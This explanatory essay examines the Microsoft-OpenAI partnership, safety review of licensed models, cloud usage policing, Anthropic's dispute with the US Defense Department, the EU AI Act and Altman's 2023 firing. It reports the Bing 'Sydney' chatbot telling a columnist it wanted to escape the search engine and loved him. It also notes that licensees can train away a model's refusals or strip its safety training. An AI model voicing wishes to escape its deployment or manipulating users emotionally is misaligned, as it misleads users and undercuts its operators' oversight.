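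OpenAI had also given up some freedom to sell its technology. The CMA found that the 2019 agreements made Microsoft solely responsible for commercializing new technologies from the partnership, and that the 2021 agreements let OpenAI commercialize some of them itself. This supports Nadella's claim that Microsoft had granted OpenAI the right to sell its own technology. But OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, so either the companies had agreed on an exception or the 2019 term was narrower than it sounds.

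The exclusive cloud contract mattered more as OpenAI's need for computing grew, because OpenAI couldn't rent chips from another supplier without a waiver from Microsoft. Microsoft granted waivers, and in January 2025 it replaced exclusivity over new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. According to the CMA, these changes enabled OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centers. Microsoft could have made that much harder by refusing, but it would also have held back a company whose growth it profited from.

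OpenAI gave the CMA two different accounts of Microsoft's influence. At first it said Microsoft could not control it or even materially influence it. Later it named five "critical inputs" over which Microsoft had some kind of hold, and gave examples of Microsoft using that hold. The CMA blacked out the inputs and the examples. OpenAI may have had tactical reasons for both accounts, since a lab under investigation wants to look independent, and one renegotiating its contracts may want a regulator to see how restrictive they are. Microsoft itself acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019.

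### Embedded staff and confidential figures

Nadella testified that Microsoft had obtained the right to embed 20 full-time employees at OpenAI and would later be entitled to embed one for every ten OpenAI employees, Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI keeps growing, so the ratio would let Microsoft embed more people over time. If OpenAI had 3,000 employees, Microsoft could embed 300.

Embedded employees can pick up know-how that nobody has written down, though they don't run the lab. One company in the FTC study called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. In at least one partnership, they could join the other company's teams and spend most of their time working with that company. Cloud engineers, who know the partner's servers better than the labs do, also helped labs by solving technical problems that were holding them up.

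The cloud companies also received business information that a lab would normally hide from a competitor. At least one could see customer counts for its partner's API, and one received weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the computing AI would need, which could help a cloud company decide where to build data centers and what chips to design.

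This information can also strengthen a partner's position in negotiations. A cloud company that knows how quickly a lab is spending its cash can estimate when the lab will need more, and may get better terms by waiting. The lab knows only as much about its partner's finances as a large public company has to publish.

According to FTC staff, one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Labs forbid ordinary customers from doing this, which is known as distillation. Cloud companies that sell many labs' models can also see which ones their customers use most, including models from labs they have no partnership with.

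How much this harms a lab depends partly on who inside the cloud company can see the information. If only the staff who manage the investment see the lab's revenue, it is of little use to the people designing a competing product. In a blog post about the study, FTC staff listed as an open question how cloud companies share information among their AI developers, investment divisions and cloud teams.

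### Was there a power to command?

In the trial evidence, the closest Microsoft came to giving OpenAI a command was a revenue target that did not depend on a contractual right. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in 2022 that the goal people in the company cited most often was $100 million of revenue. According to GeekWire's account of her deposition, Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team and its business with large companies.

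Altman was relaying what Microsoft's executives had told him, and he may have found it useful to blame an unpopular target on an investor. OpenAI could also have refused, though it would have risked money it badly needed. But if Altman's account was accurate, Microsoft changed what OpenAI's employees worked on without casting a vote or invoking a contract clause. Altman had also been eager to please during the previous negotiation, writing to Microsoft's team in February 2021 that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

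Microsoft's executives knew how the relationship with OpenAI looked. Notes from a meeting in October 2020, shortly after Musk called OpenAI "captured", include the phrase "we are effectively owning", which Gonzalez Rogers took to refer to OpenAI. GeekWire reads the notes as a discussion of how others saw the company. Either way, the phrase exaggerates Microsoft's legal position at the time, because Microsoft could not replace the directors as an owner could have.

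Nadella's distinction between rights and control is therefore a fair description of the contracts. But it leaves out how much a company can achieve with a veto and another $10 billion to invest. It also barely covers what happens once the company's intellectual property rights have made it less dependent on the lab.

### How a partner becomes a rival

Cloud companies entered these partnerships partly because they were behind in developing models. One told the FTC that it built partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another wrote that working with a lab would let it "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing" such models. One cloud company observed that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop their own models, and Google was building frontier models before it invested in Anthropic, so a cloud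 company can be a lab's rival without having learned from it.

A license can slow this process at first. GeekWire reported that Nadella called investing in OpenAI a "one-way door", because Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. Microsoft had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Executives at one cloud company in the FTC study agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when the company had already invested in a lab. A partner that stops training large models gradually loses the people who know how to do it, or never hires them.

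Microsoft tried to limit this risk. Nadella testified that it was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and therefore wanted both access to the results and knowledge of its own. In November 2023 he said Microsoft could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared overnight: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." He may have been overstating this, as he had an interest in calming shareholders during OpenAI's leadership crisis. Even with the rights and the computers to continue OpenAI's research, Microsoft might not have had researchers who could do it equally well.

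OpenAI also had a say in Microsoft's research. Besides the ban on pursuing AGI by itself, the contract in force before October 2025 capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, measured by the amount of computation involved, according to Fortune (2025). Mustafa Suleyman, who joined in March 2024 to lead Microsoft's consumer AI business, told Fortune that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Few licenses restrict a licensee's own research so heavily. These terms may have protected OpenAI better than any secrecy clause, because Microsoft could learn OpenAI's methods but could not use them, or its own, to train a model above the cap.

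On November 6, 2025, just over a week after the new agreement lifted the ban, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. In April 2026 the team's first models gave Microsoft its own speech and image technology, and Suleyman expected frontier language models to take another year or two, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet*. By June 2 the division had seven new models, and Suleyman's *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) presented them as the start of a "superintelligence lab".

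The most important of these models is MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. HotHardware reported that Microsoft trained it from scratch on commercially licensed data, without training it on the output of OpenAI's models or anyone else's. Microsoft's earlier Phi models, by contrast, had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. Microsoft's engineers may still have used methods they learned from working with OpenAI.

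The compute thresholds in the October 2025 agreement applied only to models that used OpenAI's technology, so Microsoft had a legal reason to keep that technology out of its own models. Leaving it out also appeals to business customers who worry about where a model's training data came from.

MAI-Thinking-1 was good but not the best model available. It scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, compared with 95.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% for its larger Claude Opus 4.6. Money and chips are probably not enough for Microsoft to catch up without researchers who know how to use them. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of its June keynote, states that "intelligence is now a function of compute", which would suggest that Microsoft can catch up because it owns enormous data centers. But Microsoft was already much richer than OpenAI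 in 2019, and Scott still worried then that it was falling behind.

Microsoft also doesn't need the best model to take business from OpenAI. Its customers already use its software, and many will accept a built-in model that is good enough, as The Next Web pointed out. Microsoft soon began rolling out one of the new models, MAI-Code-1-Flash, to users of GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. Each task Microsoft can handle with its own models reduces what it would lose if OpenAI withheld a new model or demanded tougher terms for the next license.

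Microsoft would find it much harder to do without OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI's payments, mostly for computing, made up most of Microsoft's AI revenue in 2026, and a better in-house model would not replace those payments. If Microsoft took many of OpenAI's customers, OpenAI could become less able to pay for the $250 billion of computing it has promised to buy.

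## Who decides whether a licensed model is safe to release, and how it may be used?

AI labs promise in their published safety policies to test a model before releasing it, and to add protections or wait if it looks dangerous. OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each policy applies only to the lab that wrote it. Microsoft runs its own copies of OpenAI's models, so unless the contract forbids it, Microsoft can put a model into a product before OpenAI thinks the model is ready. Microsoft has had its own framework for frontier models since February 2025, but it could test the same model as OpenAI and reach a different conclusion.

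A lab can try to limit what a licensee does, but some limits stop working once the licensee has the weights. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's suit against the US government, describes three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy.

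| Limit | If the lab runs the model | If a licensee runs its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Work most of the time | Work until the licensee trains them away |
| Filters and monitoring | The lab operates them and sees the results | Work only if the licensee operates them |
| Usage policy | The lab can suspend the customer's account | The lab can sue, or withhold its next model |

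### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review models before release. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in further products. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft wrote that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

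The board covered Microsoft's products as well as OpenAI's, which OpenAI's own policy could not do. But it relied on both companies to submit their models, and in 2022 Microsoft tested one on the public without submitting it.

Microsoft ran the test in India through its search engine, Bing. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. The magazine reported that Microsoft had quietly given Indian users access to GPT-4 before OpenAI released it, against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* described evidence that a version of the chatbot called "Sidney" was already behaving strangely in public testing in November 2022.

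Microsoft has changed its account of the test. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times he had heard that Microsoft ran it without the board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Shaw corrected this, saying that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand but approved them later.

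In the corrected account, the test still came before the review, which was the critics' main point. The people who used the chatbot were members of the public, and a later approval could not have protected them, although Microsoft could argue that a small experiment was not a "first release". The test seems to have done little harm. It matters mainly because OpenAI reportedly objected in advance and Microsoft, which had the model and the servers, went ahead anyway.

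OpenAI's independent directors learned of the India test outside the board's own procedures. An employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting and mentioned that Microsoft had skipped the review, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025. The nonprofit could hardly enforce a safety review if its directors were not told when Microsoft skipped one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman in 2023. Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, testified in 2026 about growing doubts that the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit company, Piedmont Exedra reported.

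### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023, and later confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 along with other technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Microsoft, 2023). OpenAI did not release GPT-4 under its own name until March 14, so for five weeks people outside the two companies could use OpenAI's best model mainly through Microsoft, its licensee.

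OpenAI warned Microsoft against adding its AI to Bing too quickly because it thought reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers might take time, according to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway. Fortune (2023) described a conversation in which it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Microsoft found that long conversations tended to produce such answers and limited users to five turns at a time.

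Microsoft had tested the chatbot before the launch. Semafor quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as writing that researchers, policy experts and engineers had "joined forces to study the potential harms of the technology". Shaw also said in 2024 that a predecessor of the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed and approved the release. If so, the reviewers approved a chatbot whose worst behavior became widely known within ten days. Testing chatbots was difficult in early 2023, and the reviewers may not have held two-hour conversations like Roose's. But the test in India had revealed similar problems three months earlier, so Microsoft had less excuse for missing them.

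OpenAI's warning was partly self-interested, since a bad first impression of GPT-4 could have hurt its own launch. Still, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she believed Microsoft would be even less devoted to safety than OpenAI, according to a trial report republished by SarkariForms. She said she had signed a letter asking for Altman's return as chief executive because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft. This is one former employee's opinion, given in a trial where OpenAI's own safety record was under attack.

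### Whose rules apply on a cloud platform?

Businesses often use a lab's models through a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which may never pass the businesses' prompts to the lab. These arrangements differ between platforms and change often.

Customers who use OpenAI's models on Azure agree to Microsoft's code of conduct. Microsoft filters their requests, looks for patterns of abuse and can suspend customers. Its staff may also read flagged prompts. In its 2025 documentation, Microsoft promised customers that OpenAI would not have access to their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI therefore could not check for itself whether Azure customers were doing things it forbade on its own API.

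Microsoft and OpenAI have had different rules on military work. The Intercept reported in 2024 that Microsoft had pitched DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to the US Defense Department in October 2023 as a way to create training images for battle management systems. At the time, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI said it had not taken part in the pitch, and Microsoft said the department had not begun using DALL-E this way. OpenAI dropped the general ban in January 2024 but kept a rule against using its tools to develop weapons. While the ban was in place, a customer that OpenAI would have turned away could apparently ask Microsoft for the same model.

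Anthropic's rules bind customers on other companies' clouds more directly. Customers who use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, accept Anthropic's usage policy as well as Amazon's terms, but Amazon polices their use. According to its 2025 documentation, Amazon copied each developer's model into accounts that the developer could not enter, so Anthropic saw neither prompts nor answers. Amazon's automated systems looked for abuse, and Amazon could ask a customer for an explanation and suspend the customer if it did not comply.

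Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud also accept Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has advised customers on both platforms to keep their own records for at least 30 days so they can investigate misuse, but this logging does not give Anthropic or the cloud company access to the records. When Microsoft added Claude to its Foundry platform in November 2025, it chose instead to have the models run initially on Anthropic's own infrastructure, while Microsoft handled access and billing. This made it much easier for Anthropic to detect misuse and cut off a customer.

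Customers have good reasons to want their prompts kept from the lab, which may compete with them or suffer a data breach. But the lab then depends on the cloud company to notice when someone breaks the lab's rules. Cloud companies don't want their services linked to crimes, but they lose revenue when they ban a customer. They may also be slower than the lab to recognize a new kind of misuse.

Whoever hosts the weights also has to protect them from theft. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. A licensee can reduce the risk by limiting which of its staff have access. In 2023 only a few teams at Microsoft could see OpenAI's code and weights, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Lokmat Times. The lab can ask for such precautions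 in the contract, but it may not learn that they failed until someone has taken the weights.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold a far more powerful customer to its terms: the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic had relaxed its rules for this work. By January 2026 the department could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

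Anthropic could not enforce these two limits itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called them "purely contractual" and found that the company could not see the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a model after delivery. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything.

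The department wanted the limits removed anyway. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, published in the American Bar Association's *Business Law Today*, treats the quarrel as one over which intellectual property rights the department buys with an AI system. In August 2025, months before the dispute, the department had published a guide to acquiring such rights. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

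Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk if it refused, a designation that lets the department exclude a supplier on national security grounds. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company.

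Hegseth's formal decision, dated March 3, relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable during a battle, even if the company meant the offer to be flexible.

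Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Lin pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal decision that they were "very close" to a deal, which was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. But she wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

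On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a separate 2018 law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted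 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

Meanwhile, by early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including for the intelligence analysis it did through a system called Maven, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried a BBC report. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, the data company that runs Maven, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Sankar had a product to defend, and the switch was probably harder than he suggested. The department missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained Claude, as 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The department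 had also expanded its work with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Anthropic lost the department as a customer but did not change its terms. There is no public evidence that the department used Claude for either forbidden purpose, though Anthropic could not have seen such use. Its only real power was to refuse a new contract, and the department could buy from competitors. Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors "never raised" such concerns. Anthropic's refusal did not by itself stop the department from using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it may still matter if it persuades other labs to insist on similar limits.

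The refusal could also have ruined a weaker company. Anthropic told the district court that the government's measures, if reinstated, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had many other customers and could survive that loss. A lab that relied on one partner for its computing, as OpenAI relied on Microsoft until 2025, would have found it much harder to refuse.

The two rulings also make it harder for labs to choose how to limit a military customer's use of their models. In California, Anthropic's lack of technical control helped its case, because a company that can't reach a deployed model can't easily sabotage it. In Washington, the restrictions trained into Claude hurt Anthropic's case. A lab that builds limits into its model may therefore look like a risk to a military customer, but if it relies on a contract instead, it has to trust the customer to obey the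 terms.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, the company that supplies a model has legal duties regardless of the model's license terms. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

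A lab can't avoid these duties by letting a licensee release the model first. Supplying a model to another company for commercial use in the EU counts as placing it on the market, so a lab in OpenAI's position in February 2023 would now have to assess GPT-4 before Microsoft launched Bing there. A test confined to India would not by itself trigger the Act.

A company that modifies a model can become a provider too. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the usual threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. If a lab used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train a model, a licensee would have to use more than 10<sup>25</sup> to modify it before taking on a provider's duties for the modified version. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but computing is a poor measure of danger, since a licensee can remove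 a model's safety training with very little of it.

The licensee has separate duties for the product it builds. For example, a company that offers a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. A licensee that makes a system "high-risk" by changing its purpose, such as by using a general chatbot to screen job applicants, takes over the provider's duties for that system. The original supplier must then provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. These rules would not have settled Anthropic's dispute, because the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

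### Guardrails for models built after AGI

Microsoft's promise about the most powerful models is much vaguer than the Act. The October 2025 agreement lets Microsoft use post-AGI models with "appropriate safety guardrails". These could be filters on Microsoft's products, limits on who may handle the weights, or a joint review like the Deployment Safety Board's. They could also just be Microsoft's own safety policy, in which case the agreement would add no new safeguards.

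Neither the joint statement that OpenAI and Microsoft issued in February 2026 nor the April announcement mentions the guardrails. The contract may define them in detail, but outsiders can't tell from these announcements who decides whether a guardrail is appropriate or what happens if Microsoft ignores it.

OpenAI made firmer promises about its own releases when it restructured in 2025. It agreed with Delaware's attorney general that a safety committee of the nonprofit could require protections for a model or halt its release. The committee's authority covers OpenAI and the companies it controls, but not Microsoft. If the committee blocked a model that Microsoft already had, whether Microsoft could still use or release it would depend on the companies' unpublished contract.

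The promise also depends on someone deciding which models count as "post-AGI", and the expert panel that would have verified this apparently no longer exists. If OpenAI has already reached AGI, as Brockman believes, Microsoft may have a duty to the public to apply these guardrails to the models that follow, but there is no known procedure for establishing this.

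## What happened when OpenAI's board acted against its partner's interests?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to the lab but had no vote on the board and no right to choose the lab's leader. By the following Tuesday, the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had fired him were giving up their seats. Microsoft, which already had a license to OpenAI's technology, had offered jobs to the lab's employees. There is no evidence that it threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing.

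### From the firing to the return

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever had prepared a report for the other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra. On November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, as interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours.

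Murati warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired, according to GeekWire. Three days later, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft worked with Altman and his managers and had no relationship with the nonprofit's board (Swisher, 2023). D'Angelo was the only director Nadella knew.

In Microsoft's first public response, on the day of the firing, Nadella (2023) wrote in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that the company had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need" and would keep working with OpenAI under Murati. In private, Microsoft was preparing for OpenAI to collapse. By Saturday evening, its lawyers had drawn up the papers for a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., short for "responsible artificial intelligence", and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday.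 Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to take on OpenAI's staff and match their pay and unvested shares, almost twice what it had committed to OpenAI itself.

OpenAI's investors spent the weekend trying and failing to persuade the board to reinstate Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that late on Sunday Sutskever told employees that Altman would not return and that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, would take over from Murati. Shortly before midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. He confirmed to Swisher the next day that anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them would have a job.

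More than 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter to the board threatening to quit and join the new subsidiary. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The two new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

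### How the offer weakened the board

A fired chief executive normally leaves the company's staff, products and equipment behind. OpenAI's directors couldn't count on that, because Microsoft owned the computers and had a license to the models, and most of the staff were threatening to follow Altman there. The board could still decide who ran OpenAI, but it had no way to prevent Altman from continuing much the same work at Microsoft with much the same people.

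Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). She said the offer also "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threats to leave, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

Her point about the mission concerns who would have authority over Altman. The directors had dismissed him because they didn't trust him to lead the lab. If he went to Microsoft with most of the researchers, he would be building the same technology for a company with a duty to its shareholders, and the nonprofit would have no authority over him. Taking him back at least kept him answerable to a board with a duty to the mission.

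Murati's messages suggest that the directors had been ready to lose their staff. In the early hours of Monday she told Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi", Field reported. She was on Altman's side by then and may have exaggerated. But if she was right, the directors would have accepted an empty OpenAI to keep Altman away from AGI. Microsoft's offer meant that they might lose the staff and still fail to keep him away from it.

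Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI. He called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. He doesn't single out Microsoft in the reported testimony, but the instability came largely from employees who had said they would go there.

### "All the IP rights and all the capability"

Nadella gave Swisher the interview on Monday, November 20, while the board was still deciding what to do. He said Microsoft had been very confident in its own ability and could carry on without OpenAI, because "we have all the IP rights and all the capability". He described Microsoft's engineers as working "below them, above them, around them".

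Musk's lawyer Steven Molo read the last phrase back to Nadella at the trial as evidence of control. Nadella answered that he had been talking about the technology, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He said he was trying to tell customers "that they can count on us" (The American Bazaar, 2026).

The interview partly supports him. He told Swisher that he didn't want any customer to worry, and companies that had just built their software on Microsoft's AI tools had good reason to worry. But he also connected the rights to OpenAI's board. Asked whether Altman might return with Microsoft holding more power, Nadella said his company would never be surprised like that again. He added that "we have all the rights", so Microsoft would make sure "the governance gets fixed". A director reading the interview on Monday would have learned that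 Microsoft thought it could manage without OpenAI and expected changes on the board.

The analyst Ben Thompson had already reached a similar conclusion in Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, published just after the hiring announcement. He pointed out that Microsoft already had a perpetual license to OpenAI's technology short of AGI, including the source code and weights. It had lacked only the people to make full use of it. Because those people were now apparently joining Microsoft, Thompson wrote, one could argue that the company had "just acquired OpenAI for $0".

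The price was wrong, since Microsoft expected to spend $25 billion, though that was still less than a third of the $86 billion valuation at which investors were negotiating to buy OpenAI shares that month. Microsoft would also have received less than the whole company. ChatGPT, with 100 million weekly users, belonged to OpenAI, and any model OpenAI later built with new staff might have been better than the ones Microsoft took over.

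Nadella's claim that Microsoft could continue the research was probably too strong. The contract capped the size of Microsoft's own models until October 2025, and the cap would presumably have applied to Altman's new team. The directors could have tried to enforce it in court, but a lawsuit takes months and their employees were threatening to leave within days.

### Microsoft's part in choosing directors

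OpenAI's own executives drew Microsoft, the company's largest investor, into the dispute. Trial exhibits include the text messages from November 17 to 21 between Nadella and Murati, whom the board had picked to run OpenAI. Murati wrote most of them. On Sunday she told Nadella that she was not putting her name to a board statement defending the decision. On Monday morning she asked him for a public statement in support of OpenAI's team, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk. She had also told Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

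Altman then asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. GeekWire obtained a version of their November 21 text thread with the names restored. Together, Nadella, Scott and Smith suggested more than ten people and objected to others.

| Candidate | Background | Response at Microsoft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google's cloud business | Nadella objected, and Scott gave a "strong, strong no" | Did not join |
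| Bing Gordon | Former Amazon director | Scott suggested him, but Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great" | Did not join |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Smith thought him "too risky" | Joined at once, left in November 2025 |

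Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. This was a sensible concern for Microsoft, which shared confidential plans with OpenAI, but it is much less clear why it should have concerned a charity. The charity might have benefited from a director who knew the cloud business and had no obligations to Microsoft.

Musk's lawyers asked why none of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in AI safety, when some of the departing directors did. "I proposed mostly general business leaders," Nadella replied, according to Luciano-Adams. He said he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed the maturity "to make sure OpenAI doesn't blow up". He wanted directors who would keep the company stable, but a board that had to be willing to risk the company for its mission might need different people.

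Nadella also said that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. Taylor, now the chair of OpenAI's board, testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. Both statements describe the law correctly, and the directors didn't do everything Microsoft wanted. Summers joined despite Smith's objection, and D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, kept his seat. Altman stayed off the board until 2024.

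The formal answer leaves out how candidates reached the directors. Altman wouldn't come back without a board he could accept, and he checked names with Microsoft before accepting them. When he proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, he asked Microsoft's executives, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers' phone number. Candidates Microsoft strongly opposed were therefore unlikely to reach a vote. GeekWire calls this "something closer to a shadow veto", which seems fair for the two people Nadella ruled out. The thread is weaker evidence that Microsoft picked the board, because only one of the people its executives suggested ever joined.

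### Other explanations

Many employees were ready to leave before Microsoft offered them anything. Several researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, resigned on Friday night. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign. Loyalty was one reason, and money was probably another. Fortune (2023) reported that the investors negotiating to buy existing shares at the $86 billion valuation had some leverage over OpenAI, mostly through its employees. Employees who hoped to sell their shares would have wanted the company back to normal quickly.

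But shares usually discourage people from quitting, because those who leave lose any that haven't vested. Microsoft had budgeted to make up for that loss. Employees who expected this could threaten to leave without risking much of their own money. Few other employers could have spent $25 billion on new staff, and even fewer had enough chips for them to do their work. The employees wanted Altman back because of their loyalty and their shares, but Microsoft's offer helps explain why the directors believed they would leave.

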